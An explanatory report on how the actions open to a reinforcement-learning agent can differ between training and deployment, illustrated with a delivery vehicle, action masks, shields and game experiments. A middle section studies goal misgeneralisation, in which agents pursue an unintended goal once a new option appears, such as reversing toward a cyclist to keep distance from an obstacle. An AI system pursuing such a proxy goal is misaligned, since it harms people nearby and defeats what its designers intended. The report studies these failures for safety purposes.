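# Matching the actions available in training to those available in deployment in safety-critical reinforcement learning

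## What an action set is and how training and deployment can differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. Its developers give it a list of choices and a numerical score for what happens next, rather than the right decision for each case. Over many attempts, the program comes to favour the choices that lead to higher scores. Engineers use or study it for tasks such as driving, robotics, energy management and medical treatment. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can hurt people or damage property or the environment.

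A program trained by reinforcement learning learns about the actions available to it during training. Even a well-trained program may have different actions available in deployment. A vehicle may gain a reverse gear after training, or a software assistant may gain a new tool. The deployed system may also lack actions that the program relied on while it learned.

### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto give the standard textbook account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *agent* is the program that learns and decides, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current *state*, such as the readings of a vehicle's range sensors, and picks an *action*. One step later, it receives a number, called the *reward*, and a description of the new state.

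The agent aims for a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the coming rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. Many methods learn a policy by estimating *action values*. The action value Q(s,a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The simplest way to estimate it is to average the totals that followed each time the agent took a in s. This average converges on the true value as the number of trials grows without limit, but the method gives no estimate if the agent has never taken a in s.

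Sutton and Barto's notation separates the actions available in a state from the effects of those actions. The dynamics function, p(s′,r|s,a), describes the effects by giving the probability that taking action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. An action in this scheme is only a command. A robot's motors and mechanical linkages belong to the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. For example, "brake hard" is the signal the agent sends, while the brakes, the tyres and the wet road are all part of the environment.

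### Two action sets

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes A(s) for the set of actions that the agent can execute in state s, since the choices can depend on the state. In an example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to base to recharge. When the battery is high, it can only search or wait, because the designers considered recharging in that state always foolish.

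The *training action set*, A_train(s), contains the actions that the agent can take in state s while it learns. The *deployment action set*, A_deploy(s), contains those it can take in state s once the system is in use. An action in A_deploy(s) but not in A_train(s) is a *missing action*. An action belongs to the training set only if it has its real effect during training. If a simulator accepts the command "call an operator" and then does nothing, that action is not in the training set, even if the software's documentation lists it.

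Take a delivery vehicle that finds an obstacle close ahead. In training, it may do one of two things in this state: "continue" or "brake hard". In deployment it may also "reverse" or "call an operator". The two sets are

- A_train(s) = {continue, brake hard}
- A_deploy(s) = {continue, brake hard, reverse, call an operator}

and two actions are missing. One of them, "reverse", is a movement. The other is a *hand-over action*, by which the agent stops, abstains, asks for help or passes control to a person or a backup system. A gap like this needs no great blunder. One team writes a simulator for forward driving, and another team later connects the gearbox and a radio link.

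*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar vehicle, a simulated two-wheeled one trained to carry goods past an obstacle and several unsafe zones. Its actions are a speed for each wheel between −1 and 1, so reverse is available from the start. If the simulator had cut off all negative speeds, reverse would have been a missing action, and the gap would have been hard to spot because the command would still have consisted of two wheel speeds.

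The actions available in training and deployment have to be compared state by state. Suppose the delivery vehicle can reverse in training, but only inside the depot. The overall lists of commands would then match, because both include "reverse", but the action would still be missing in training from the one state where the vehicle most needs it.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The simplest difference is an action that is available in deployment but missing from training. If "reverse" is missing, the agent has never tried it near an obstacle, so the probability its policy gives that action in deployment is not based on trials.

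An action available in training can also be unavailable in deployment. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, list ordinary causes: actuators fail, construction or traffic closes roads, and products go out of stock. Falling back on the next-best action may not make up for the loss, because earlier decisions may have depended on the missing action. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, show this with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can stay or go, and either choice earns 1/2. Going leads to the second state, from which two actions lead back: "Down", which is always available and earns 0, and "Up", which earns 1 but is available only with probability p.

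An agent that assumes "Up" is always available will go every time. Going earns 1/2 on one step and p, on average, on the next, while staying put earns 1/2 on every step. Going is therefore worse whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.2, it earns 0.7 over two steps, compared with 1 for staying. The agent makes this mistake in the first state, where every action is available. A delivery vehicle trained with a reliable operator link could similarly drive into narrow lanes because an operator always got it out in training, and once it is in a lane without radio signal, it is too late to choose another route.

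An action can also keep its name but change its effect. A heavier load or worn brake pads change what "brake hard" does but leave A_deploy(s) unchanged, because the brakes are part of the environment. The same can happen when an agent acts through lower-level controllers. In Sutton and Barto's example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes chemicals, the agent sets target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers work the heaters and motors. If those controllers are replaced, the same target may produce a different course of temperatures. Simulators are probably the most common source of the problem, because an agent that trains in one learns what each action does in the simulator.

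Deployment may also offer finer control over an action than training did. If training offers only "brake hard" and the deployed vehicle accepts ten levels of braking, most of those levels are strictly missing actions, though they are related to one the policy has used. How far experience of full braking carries over to light braking depends on the vehicle and on how the policy represents the command, so the shared word "brake" is not enough reason to assume that it does.

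Finally, the action sets in training and deployment can match even though the agent hardly ever tried one of the actions in training. Suppose the agent reversed near an obstacle only twice in a million steps, and both times there happened to be a wall behind it. Its estimate of Q(s, reverse) is then based on those two attempts. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) points out that when outcomes are partly random, the agent needs to repeat the same state–action pair several times. The share of relevant pairs tried in training or testing is called the *state–action coverage*. When coverage is low, the agent may know about as little about an action as if it had been missing from training, and comparing the two action sets won't reveal this.

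### New situations are a separate problem

All four mismatches concern what the agent can do, or has done, in a given state. They differ from a change in the states themselves, which machine-learning researchers call *distribution shift*: the inputs in use differ in some meaningful way from those in development. A vehicle that trains in dry weather and then meets snow has this problem even if its commands never change. (The snow may also alter what braking does, in which case it has both.)

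Tests by Imrie and colleagues illustrate the difference between a change in the available actions and a change in the situations a vehicle encounters. Their vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It met both requirements in 500 trials with random starting positions, reaching the goal in 60.8% of them and spending an average of 15.51 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The vehicle failed both requirements, with a success rate of 57.6% and an average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones. The wheel-speed commands were the same in both tests and only the starting situations differed, so perfectly matching the action sets would not have prevented the failure.

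The opposite case, in which the available actions change but the surroundings do not, is easier to overlook. If the delivery vehicle is deployed on the same streets where it trained, but with its reverse gear now connected, the agent has an action it never had in training. A monitor that compares current sensor readings with training data would not detect this change, because all the readings are familiar.

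The distinction between the two problems depends on what developers count as part of the state. If they add "the operator link is working" to the state description, the link's failure becomes a new state with its own, smaller action set. Boutilier and colleagues use this method in their analysis, but it can double the number of states for every action that may be unavailable. With ten such actions, each original state becomes as many as 1,024.

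### What has to match

For every state s that the system can reach in use, the requirement has two parts:

1. *Availability.* A_train(s) = A_deploy(s). Where availability varies at random, each possible set of actions should turn up with the same probability in training as in use.
2. *Effect.* For every action a in that set, the probabilities of the next states, p(s′|s,a), are the same in training as in use.

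No simulator reproduces brakes and tyres perfectly, so exact equality in the second part is unattainable. In practice, the remaining differences must be too small to change which actions are safe or which one is best. The random case in the first part is also less strict than it appears. If the agent's policy takes the currently available set as an additional input, as Chandak and colleagues propose, the agent can at least respond when an action is unavailable, although "Up" and "Down" show that it still needs a reasonable estimate of how often this will happen.

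The requirement does not cover how often the agent takes each action, which may differ between training and use, and usually should. A learning agent has to try actions that look poor to find out whether they are. A delivery vehicle might brake hard in half of its training runs and once a month on the road, without harming what it has learned about braking. Imrie and colleagues deliberately let training episodes run to 500 steps, twice as long as the vehicle's energy would last on a mission, so that the agent would explore more states and actions. But each relevant action must occur often enough in training, in enough of the relevant states, for the agent to estimate its value reliably.

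### Who decides what belongs in the sets

Before two action sets can be matched, someone must decide which actions belong in them. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, question whether developers can determine the permissible actions in advance, and whether doing so might bar the agent from the action that is in fact the safe one. They add that limits on learning could tie a system to its designers' own idea of safety, which may be too pessimistic, and that under certain conditions excessive constraints might make the whole system less safe. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it establishes that the danger is possible but does not measure how common it is.

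The can-collecting robot shows the danger. Its designers assumed that a search started on a high battery would never run it flat. Recharging on a high battery therefore looked foolish, and they removed the option. If the robot has an old battery for which the assumption is false, returning early to recharge may be the safe action, but the robot cannot take it.

Bragg and Habli ask whether either action set contains the actions the agent will need, which is a separate question from whether the two sets match. A vehicle that can only continue or brake hard, both in training and on the road, meets the matching requirement. But it still can't escape when a lorry is closing from behind and the only escape is to reverse.

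The two concerns conflict when developers discover a missing action and must either add it to training or remove it from the deployed system. Removing it is easier and restores the match at once, but Bragg and Habli worry about this remedy. Adding it can be risky, because an agent learns to reverse near obstacles by trying it, and some attempts will end badly. Bragg and Habli suggest training in simulated environments, where mistakes harm nobody, but concede that differences between simulated and actual environments complicate the idea. Here again, an action may have the same name in both environments but different effects. An added action can also be dangerous even after the agent has practised it. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that earns a high score by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. It therefore seems better for developers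 to decide what the system should be able to do before they check that the action sets match. If they start with the match, the shortest list of actions is the easiest to verify, but it may omit one needed to prevent an accident.

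## What a learner learns about an action it was never offered

If engineers connect a delivery vehicle's reverse gear after training, the vehicle's software can ignore the new "reverse" command and drive as it did before. Or it can compute a number for "reverse" and compare it with the numbers for "continue" and "brake hard". The agent learned the numbers for "continue" and "brake hard" from trials, but it never tried "reverse". The source of the number for "reverse" depends on the learning method.

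### Value-based learners

A value-based learner estimates action values and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, which engineers call acting *greedily*. The simplest kind keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning, a widely used method of this kind, then changes one entry:

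Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Every other entry stays as it was. If training never offers "reverse" in state s, then Q(s, reverse) ends training at whatever number the programmer or a random-number generator put there at the start. (If the code carelessly takes the maximum over all entries, including those for missing actions, the arbitrary number also leaks into the estimates for the other actions. This error does most damage when an agent learns from recorded data.)

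Tables are impractical for camera images or range readings, so a deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network. According to *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019), the network is trained to minimise the average of (y − Q(s,a;θ))². Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and the target y is the reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state, computed with an older copy of the parameters. Only the output for the action the agent took appears in the squared difference.

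That doesn't quite mean that the output for a missing action stays still. In a common design, the early layers turn the state into a list of features, φ(s), and the last layer has separate weights for each action:

Q(s,a) = w_a · φ(s) + b_a

An update after "brake hard" changes w_brake, b_brake and the early layers, but not w_reverse or b_reverse. The output for "reverse" can still change, because both actions use the features that the early layers compute. Suppose there is a single feature with value 2, w_reverse is 0.5 and b_reverse is 0, so the output for "reverse" is 1. If training on braking raises the feature to 6, the output for "reverse" rises to 3, even though the vehicle has never reversed.

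Kenton and colleagues show that a network's random starting parameters can strongly affect its output where training constrains that output only loosely. They trained nine DQNs, each with different starting parameters, to cross small grids containing one goal cell and one lava cell. In one unseen grid, one of the nine networks gave its highest value to the move into the lava, while the average of all nine avoided it. The four moves were the same in training and testing, so this is evidence about new situations, and it is a single example chosen as an illustration. But the networks had taken the left move thousands of times in training. For an action never taken in training, there is even less to make networks with different starting parameters agree on its value.

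Other networks take a description of the action as an input and use one scoring function for all actions. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) uses this design for agents that must choose among unfamiliar tools. The missing action has no weights of its own, so its score is extrapolated entirely from training on the other actions. The same happens with continuous commands. A network trained only on wheel speeds between 0 and 1 will still return a value for −0.5. That value may be sensible if reversing slowly resembles driving forward slowly, but it may also be badly wrong, because driving forward provides no data on collisions with objects behind the vehicle. Jain and colleagues found that without precautions their agents overfitted to the actions in training.

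### Policy-gradient learners

A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The network computes a score z_a, called a *logit*, for each action, and the *softmax* formula turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

The policy π is a softmax over the logits of the available actions. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and the result beats expectations by G. In the simplest version, with a separate logit for every state and action, the update adds αG(1 − π(a|s)) to the logit of a, where α is the learning rate, and subtracts αGπ(b|s) from the logit of every other available action b. If the software excludes "reverse" during training, the probability of "reverse" is 0 and its logit does not change.

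These additions and subtractions cancel exactly, so training changes the gaps between the available logits but not their average. For example, suppose all logits start at 0 and training takes "brake hard" to 3 and "continue" to −3. The vehicle then brakes in 99.75% of encounters with an obstacle. If engineers now enable "reverse" and "call an operator" with their logits still at 0, each gets a probability of about 4.5%. Over 20 such encounters, the chance that the vehicle reverses at least once is about 60%.

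If the logits for the two trained actions had started at 5 instead, they would have ended at 8 and 2. The vehicle would behave identically in training, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But in deployment it would reverse about once in 3,000 encounters instead of once in 22. Nobody chose either rate, and more braking practice would not favour one over the other.

The software may also let the agent select the missing action in training but give it no useful effect. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses an action that is invalid in every state the agent has visited but valid in one it has not yet reached. Each failed attempt lowers the action's logit, and the reduction carries over to the unvisited state through shared features. An agent whose simulator accepts "call an operator" and ignores it could be deployed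 on the road having learned that calling is useless. Excluding the action in training prevents this carry-over, but the agent still learns nothing about what calling does.

### Extra actions cannot lower the best achievable value

None of this makes extra actions harmful in themselves. Suppose that A_train(s) is contained in A_deploy(s) for every state s. Suppose also that the starting states and the discount rate are the same in both settings, and that every shared action keeps its effects and rewards, so that p(s′,r|s,a) is unchanged. Then two things follow:

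1. A policy that uses only the training actions has the same value in deployment as in training.
2. The best achievable value in deployment is at least as high as the best achievable value in training.

To prove the first, take any policy π that gives all its probability to training actions. The probability of a particular run, from a starting state s₀ through action a₀ to state s₁ and so on, is

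p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁,r₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × …

Every factor is the same in the two settings, so each run has the same probability and the same total reward, and the average total is also the same. The second claim holds because every policy possible in training is also possible in deployment, along with others that use the new actions. The maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller than the maximum over part of it.

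The assumptions exclude some realistic cases. If the reversing gear adds weight and lengthens the braking distance, a shared action has a different effect. If depot staff start leaving pallets in the lanes because an operator can now steer the vehicle out, the surroundings have changed. The result also does not cover deployments that lose an action, such as the two-state example from Boutilier and colleagues in which "Up" was only sometimes available.

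Within those assumptions, the shortfall of a policy confined to the old actions splits neatly into two parts. Write V* for the best achievable value in each setting and V^π for the value of the confined policy:

V*_deploy − V^π = (V*_deploy − V*_train) + (V*_train − V^π)

The last bracket is the loss from imperfect learning, which more training could reduce. The bracket before it is what the vehicle forgoes by never using the new actions. A policy that uses them has no such guarantee, since its value depends on what those actions do and on estimates that training never corrected. Leaving an action out of training can therefore do harm either because the vehicle forgoes a better option or because it uses a new one without practice.

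### The vehicle with numbers

In this example, the vehicle has four possible actions near the obstacle. "Continue" has a true value of −10 and "brake hard" has a true value of −4. "Call an operator" has a true value of −1 because it causes only a short delay, and "reverse" has a true value of −30 because a cyclist is often behind. In training, the agent could only continue or brake hard, and it has learned the values of those two actions perfectly.

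A vehicle confined to its old actions brakes and gets −4. It forgoes 3, the difference between braking and calling an operator. If the software enables all four actions, a greedy agent's choice depends on the two untrained outputs:

| Output for "call an operator" | Output for "reverse" | Greedy choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −50 | brake hard | −4 |
| −6 | 0 | reverse | −30 |
| 0 | −6 | call an operator | −1 |

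The middle row is the dangerous one, and it can arise simply from starting the value estimates at zero, which is a natural choice. If every reward is negative, zero is better than anything the agent can actually get. This optimism can be useful during training, because the agent tries every action that looks attractive and disappointing results then lower the estimates. An agent that stopped learning before reversing became available gets no such correction, so it reverses every time.

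Letting the agent keep learning on the road would fix the estimate, but the vehicle would first take the −30 action twice. With a step size of 0.1, one reversal lowers the output for "reverse" from 0 to −3. That is still higher than the −4 for braking, so the vehicle reverses again. The next update lowers the output to −5.7, and the vehicle goes back to braking.

Starting every untrained output at −50 avoids the accident, but the vehicle then never calls the operator. Further learning doesn't help a greedy agent, because it gets no evidence about an action it never takes. An underestimate of a new action's value can therefore last indefinitely, whereas an overestimate tends to be corrected only after the agent takes the action and has an accident. In a safety-critical system the pessimistic start is the better default, provided that developers don't assume the vehicle never needs help because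 it never calls the operator.

The policy-gradient vehicle falls between these cases. With logits of 3 and −3 for the trained actions and 0 for the new ones, its average value per encounter drops from about −4.01 in training to about −5.05 in deployment. The value drops because the vehicle reverses as often as it calls the operator, and reversing is 26 worse than braking while calling is only 3 better.

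### Why the training score cannot reveal either failure

All three agents in the table get exactly −4 in training because the product used in the proof above, which gives the probability of a training run, includes the policy's probabilities only for training actions. The network's output for an excluded action does not affect those probabilities. Developers could change b_reverse from −50 to 0 or to a million without changing any training run or its rewards.

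Testing in new environments can expose most failures of generalisation, but it can't show how an agent would use an action that the tests also leave out. Kenton and colleagues found that agents could perform perfectly on their training grids and still enter the lava on unseen ones. Tests on fresh grids exposed this fault because the agents could already move in any direction. If a delivery company tested its vehicle on a thousand new streets with the reverse gear disconnected, it would never see a fault in how the vehicle uses reverse. To learn about that from a driving test, the testers must make reverse available, with its real effect.

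Developers can inspect the untrained output without driving. They could also compare it across several separately trained networks, as Kenton and colleagues did with their nine. A wide spread would be a useful warning, but agreement would mean little, because networks that all start with an output of −50 for "reverse" can agree closely without having learned about reversing. Kenton and colleagues also tested whether disagreement could predict accidents in a platform game called CoinRun. With ten training levels, the spread of five agents' estimates improved predictions of a fall into lava one step ahead, but it helped less over longer periods and with more training levels. The agents estimated how good a *state* was, so this monitor, like one based on sensor readings, would probably not detect a newly connected gear.

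### When two goals recommend the same choice

Even an agent that predicts exactly what reversing does could choose it when doing so is dangerous, because its behavior in training, with a narrow set of actions, can fit more than one goal.

If the designers reward the vehicle for avoiding harm and delay, the agent might instead learn the goal of staying as far as possible from the obstacle ahead. Braking stops the vehicle two metres short of the obstacle and continuing ends in a collision, so an agent with either goal would always brake if these were its only two actions. Reversing would put six metres between the vehicle and the obstacle, so an agent with the distance goal would reverse once it had that option, even if a cyclist is behind the vehicle. Better predictions of what "reverse" does would not prevent this, because they would only help the agent reverse more accurately.

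The formal version of this problem comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats two reward functions as equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal policies under every possible set of actions, every set of effects and every discount rate. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes behaviour, so these differences can be ignored. Other differences can change behaviour but may stay hidden in any one environment. In the paper's grid example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, so the observer can't tell whether only x is rewarding or a square y on the way is too. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four,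 the agent goes to y, which shows that y is also rewarding.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose the effects of actions can recover the rewards of d states to within an error ε, using a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. In each state, the agent can either stay put or accept a gamble between the best and the worst state, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent's preference switches. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if agents receive a bonus for varied behaviour, observing them in sufficiently different environments determines their reward up to a constant. Developers are in a similar position to the observers in these two results when they watch a trained vehicle brake and infer that it has learned to avoid harm.

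Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that trained agents can end up with the wrong one of two goals that coincide in training. In this failure, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. In their version of CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

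Their experiment with coloured objects is closer to the case of an agent with a narrow set of options. In training, each maze contained a yellow line, and the agent learned to go to it. In testing, each maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between shape and colour for the first time. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The reward was correct throughout, but in training the agent could earn it without learning which property mattered.

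The agents in these experiments used the same commands in training and testing, and only the levels changed, so the experiments are indirect evidence about missing actions. The same reasoning applies, however, because what matters is whether the agent ever faces a choice in training where the goals require different behaviour. Either a new object or a new gear can create such a choice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it.

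When different goals earn the same reward in training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's parameters that score equally well in training but differ in testing. Which one training reaches depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including its random starting parameters. In one of the paper's games, agents collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these don't show how common it is.

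Later work has looked at whether such choices follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a single object in a maze, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. Nothing in training constrained the choice between the two. Even so, when the researchers used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

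This regularity offers some hope of predicting what an agent will do with a new option, and Brown and Young built a model that does so fairly well from the training history. But it also means that a wrong preference is likely to recur in every vehicle that runs the same policy. The predictions don't yet generalise far. Brown and Young found that shape usually counted for more than colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues strongly favoured colour, even though both teams used mazes and the same learning algorithm. Brown and Young also tested only one network design, with a single training run for each agent.

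Including the separating choice in training is a more dependable remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that this share is not always enough. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can do as well as possible on the unintended goal and still do badly on the intended one. Their first theorem implies that if distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, a training process that stops within 1% of the best possible score may produce an agent that ignores the intended goal completely. In experiments with ordinary random sampling of levels, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in two of the three tasks, and about 1% in the third.

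Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let an adversary select the training levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score, a shortfall known as *regret*. In theory, an agent whose regret stays within a small margin on every level also scores within that margin of the best achievable on any mixture of the levels. In a maze, the method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas random sampling had needed about 10%. It did worse than random sampling in a more complex task where the program estimated regret poorly. An adversary that could only reselect existing levels could not help when none of them was distinguishing.

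That last limitation matters for missing actions because the theorem assumes one set of actions for all levels. Even an adversary that could rearrange every street and obstacle could not expose the vehicle's distance goal while the reverse gear was disconnected. Developers would have to connect the gear during training, in states where the two goals favor different actions. Practice in an empty depot would not be enough, because backing away from an obstacle with nobody behind satisfies the distance goal without causing harm.

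## Masks and shields that restrict training but are absent later

Developers often remove actions from training on purpose, because the actions would achieve nothing or would cause an accident. An *action mask* is a filter that gives listed actions zero probability before the agent chooses. A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces actions that fail a safety check, and engineers call some shields *run-time assurance*. Both can make training faster or safer. But if the deployed system runs without the mask or shield, the agent can take actions whose consequences it never experienced. The mask or shield may also have produced some of the good behaviour that developers saw in training.

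### How a mask changes what the agent learns

In a policy-gradient network, a mask replaces the logit of every forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The forbidden actions then have almost no probability, and the probabilities of the other actions are scaled up proportionally so that they sum to 1.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four actions whose logits all equal 1. The table below applies its numbers to the delivery vehicle, with "reverse" as the masked action. The vehicle brakes hard and earns a reward of 1. The update columns show the resulting change in each logit before it is scaled by the learning rate.

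| Action | Probability, no mask | Update, no mask | Probability, "reverse" masked | Update, "reverse" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake hard (taken) | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| continue | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| call an operator | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| reverse | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Without the mask, the update slightly lowers the logit of every action that the vehicle did not take. Masking "reverse" leaves its logit unchanged, because that logit no longer affects any probability. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so masking doesn't corrupt learning. But training improves the policy that the network and mask produce together, and the network may perform poorly without the mask.

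The zero in the last column applies only to updates from this state. Suppose the mask allows reversing in the depot, where it is often useful. Training there raises the logit for "reverse", and part of the increase carries over to the street through any features the depot and the street share. Because the mask blocks reversing on the street, no bad outcome there pushes the logit back down.

Huang and Ontañón also tested a faulty implementation that samples actions from the masked probabilities but updates the policy with the unmasked formula. Each update then lowers the logits of forbidden actions as if the agent had been free to take them. The agents still learned, but their policies changed much more sharply between updates. On the largest map tested, they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

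### An early test of removing the mask

The experiments used µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had to send a worker to gather resources and return them to base, and a score of 40 counted as solving the task. Each command specifies a map square that should contain a unit to move. On the largest map, only about two of the 576 squares contain one, so a random command is nearly always invalid. The mask prevented the agent from choosing empty squares.

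Agents with the mask scored 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that instead paid a penalty for invalid commands did well only on the smallest map and never averaged more than 1 on the others. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from the mask-trained agents, the average scores fell to 33.5, 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4, from the smallest map to the largest. On the two largest maps, the agents issued 150 or more commands to squares without a valid unit, in games of at most 200 steps.

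Agents trained with a mask lost much of their skill when it was removed, but they still did far better on the larger maps than agents trained with penalties. Huang and Ontañón drew a mildly encouraging conclusion. That seems fair for a strategy game, where an invalid command only wastes a turn, but it is less reassuring for a vehicle whose mask kept it from reversing into cyclists.

### Valid action suppression

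If masks create dependence, developers might prefer to train without them and let the agent discover which actions fail. But this leads to the carry-over described earlier, *valid action suppression*, in which failed attempts at an action also make the agent less likely to choose it in states where it would work.

The main theorem of *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* puts a number on the loss. Suppose action a is invalid in every state the agent has visited and always worse there than some valid action. Suppose also that each logit is a sum of features weighted for that action, w_a · φ(s), and that the features themselves stay fixed. One training step with learning rate η then changes the logit of a in an unvisited state s* by −κ, where

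κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)]

The average E runs over the visited states. The factor c(s) is the probability of a in state s, multiplied by how far a falls short of the policy's average result there. The drop κ is positive whenever the features of s* overlap with this weighted average of the visited ones. If the total drop after T steps is K and there are n actions, all equally likely at the start, then

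π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The proof uses the fact that the changes to all the logits in a state sum to zero. If the logit of a falls, the others must rise on average, so the sum in the denominator of the softmax can't shrink to compensate. With 43 actions, a total drop of 5.5 in an action's logit reduces its probability from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000.

A common way to keep an agent trying things is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. The theorem shows that a bonus with weight β eventually stops the decline at a probability of at least exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount rate. Two of the three network designs in the experiments used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With a largest reward of 1, the guaranteed minimum is only e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero.

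The experiments used games in which some essential actions are seldom possible. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the agent must descend staircases, but "descend" works only on a staircase and only after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a game of rooms and corridors with 11 actions, "open door" works only beside a closed door. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a usable staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In the corridor game, the probability of "open door" beside a closed door fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001.

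The unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion steps, those with the largest network averaged 43.9 in Craftax, compared with 45.6 for agents that trained and played with a mask. In a simpler version of the game, they scored slightly higher than the masked agents. Suppression therefore set them back for a long time but not permanently. Their recovery depended on reaching staircases often enough to relearn what "descend" does, and an agent may not encounter a rare emergency often enough to relearn the action for it.

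### Why mask-trained agents fail without the true mask

A mask prevents suppression, but it also removes any reason for the network to learn where an action is possible. After training with a mask, the network's internal features in states where an action was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher with its features in states where the action was invalid. The network also gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in places with no usable staircase, which did no harm only because the mask cancelled it.

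One remedy is to train a *validity classifier*, which shares the policy's layers and has an extra output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask filters the actions and provides the classifier's labels. In deployment, the agent can choose only actions whose predicted probability of being valid is above 0.5. Few actions are valid at any moment, and many classification mistakes would not change what the agent does, so the better of two training methods gives more weight to mistakes that would alter the policy.

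The table gives average scores for the largest network, over four training runs. The agents in the first row never used a mask.

| Training | Craftax, true mask | Craftax, predicted mask | Corridor-5, true mask | Corridor-5, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mask | 43.9 | 43.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| mask and classifier, standard weighting | 45.0 | 21.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
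| mask and classifier, weighted by effect on policy | 48.8 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, and the two smaller networks fell to the same score. Each health point counts for 0.1 in Craftax, so an agent gets −0.9 by losing nine of them and achieving nothing. According to an appendix, the scores collapsed because the mask-only agents had no trained classifier. This leaves it unclear whether they played with no mask or with the output of an untrained predictor, which could block the right actions as well as let through the wrong ones. The drop is therefore poor evidence of how badly an agent does when its mask is removed. The high probability of "descend" where descending is impossible and the partial loss that Huang and Ontañón measured are better evidence.

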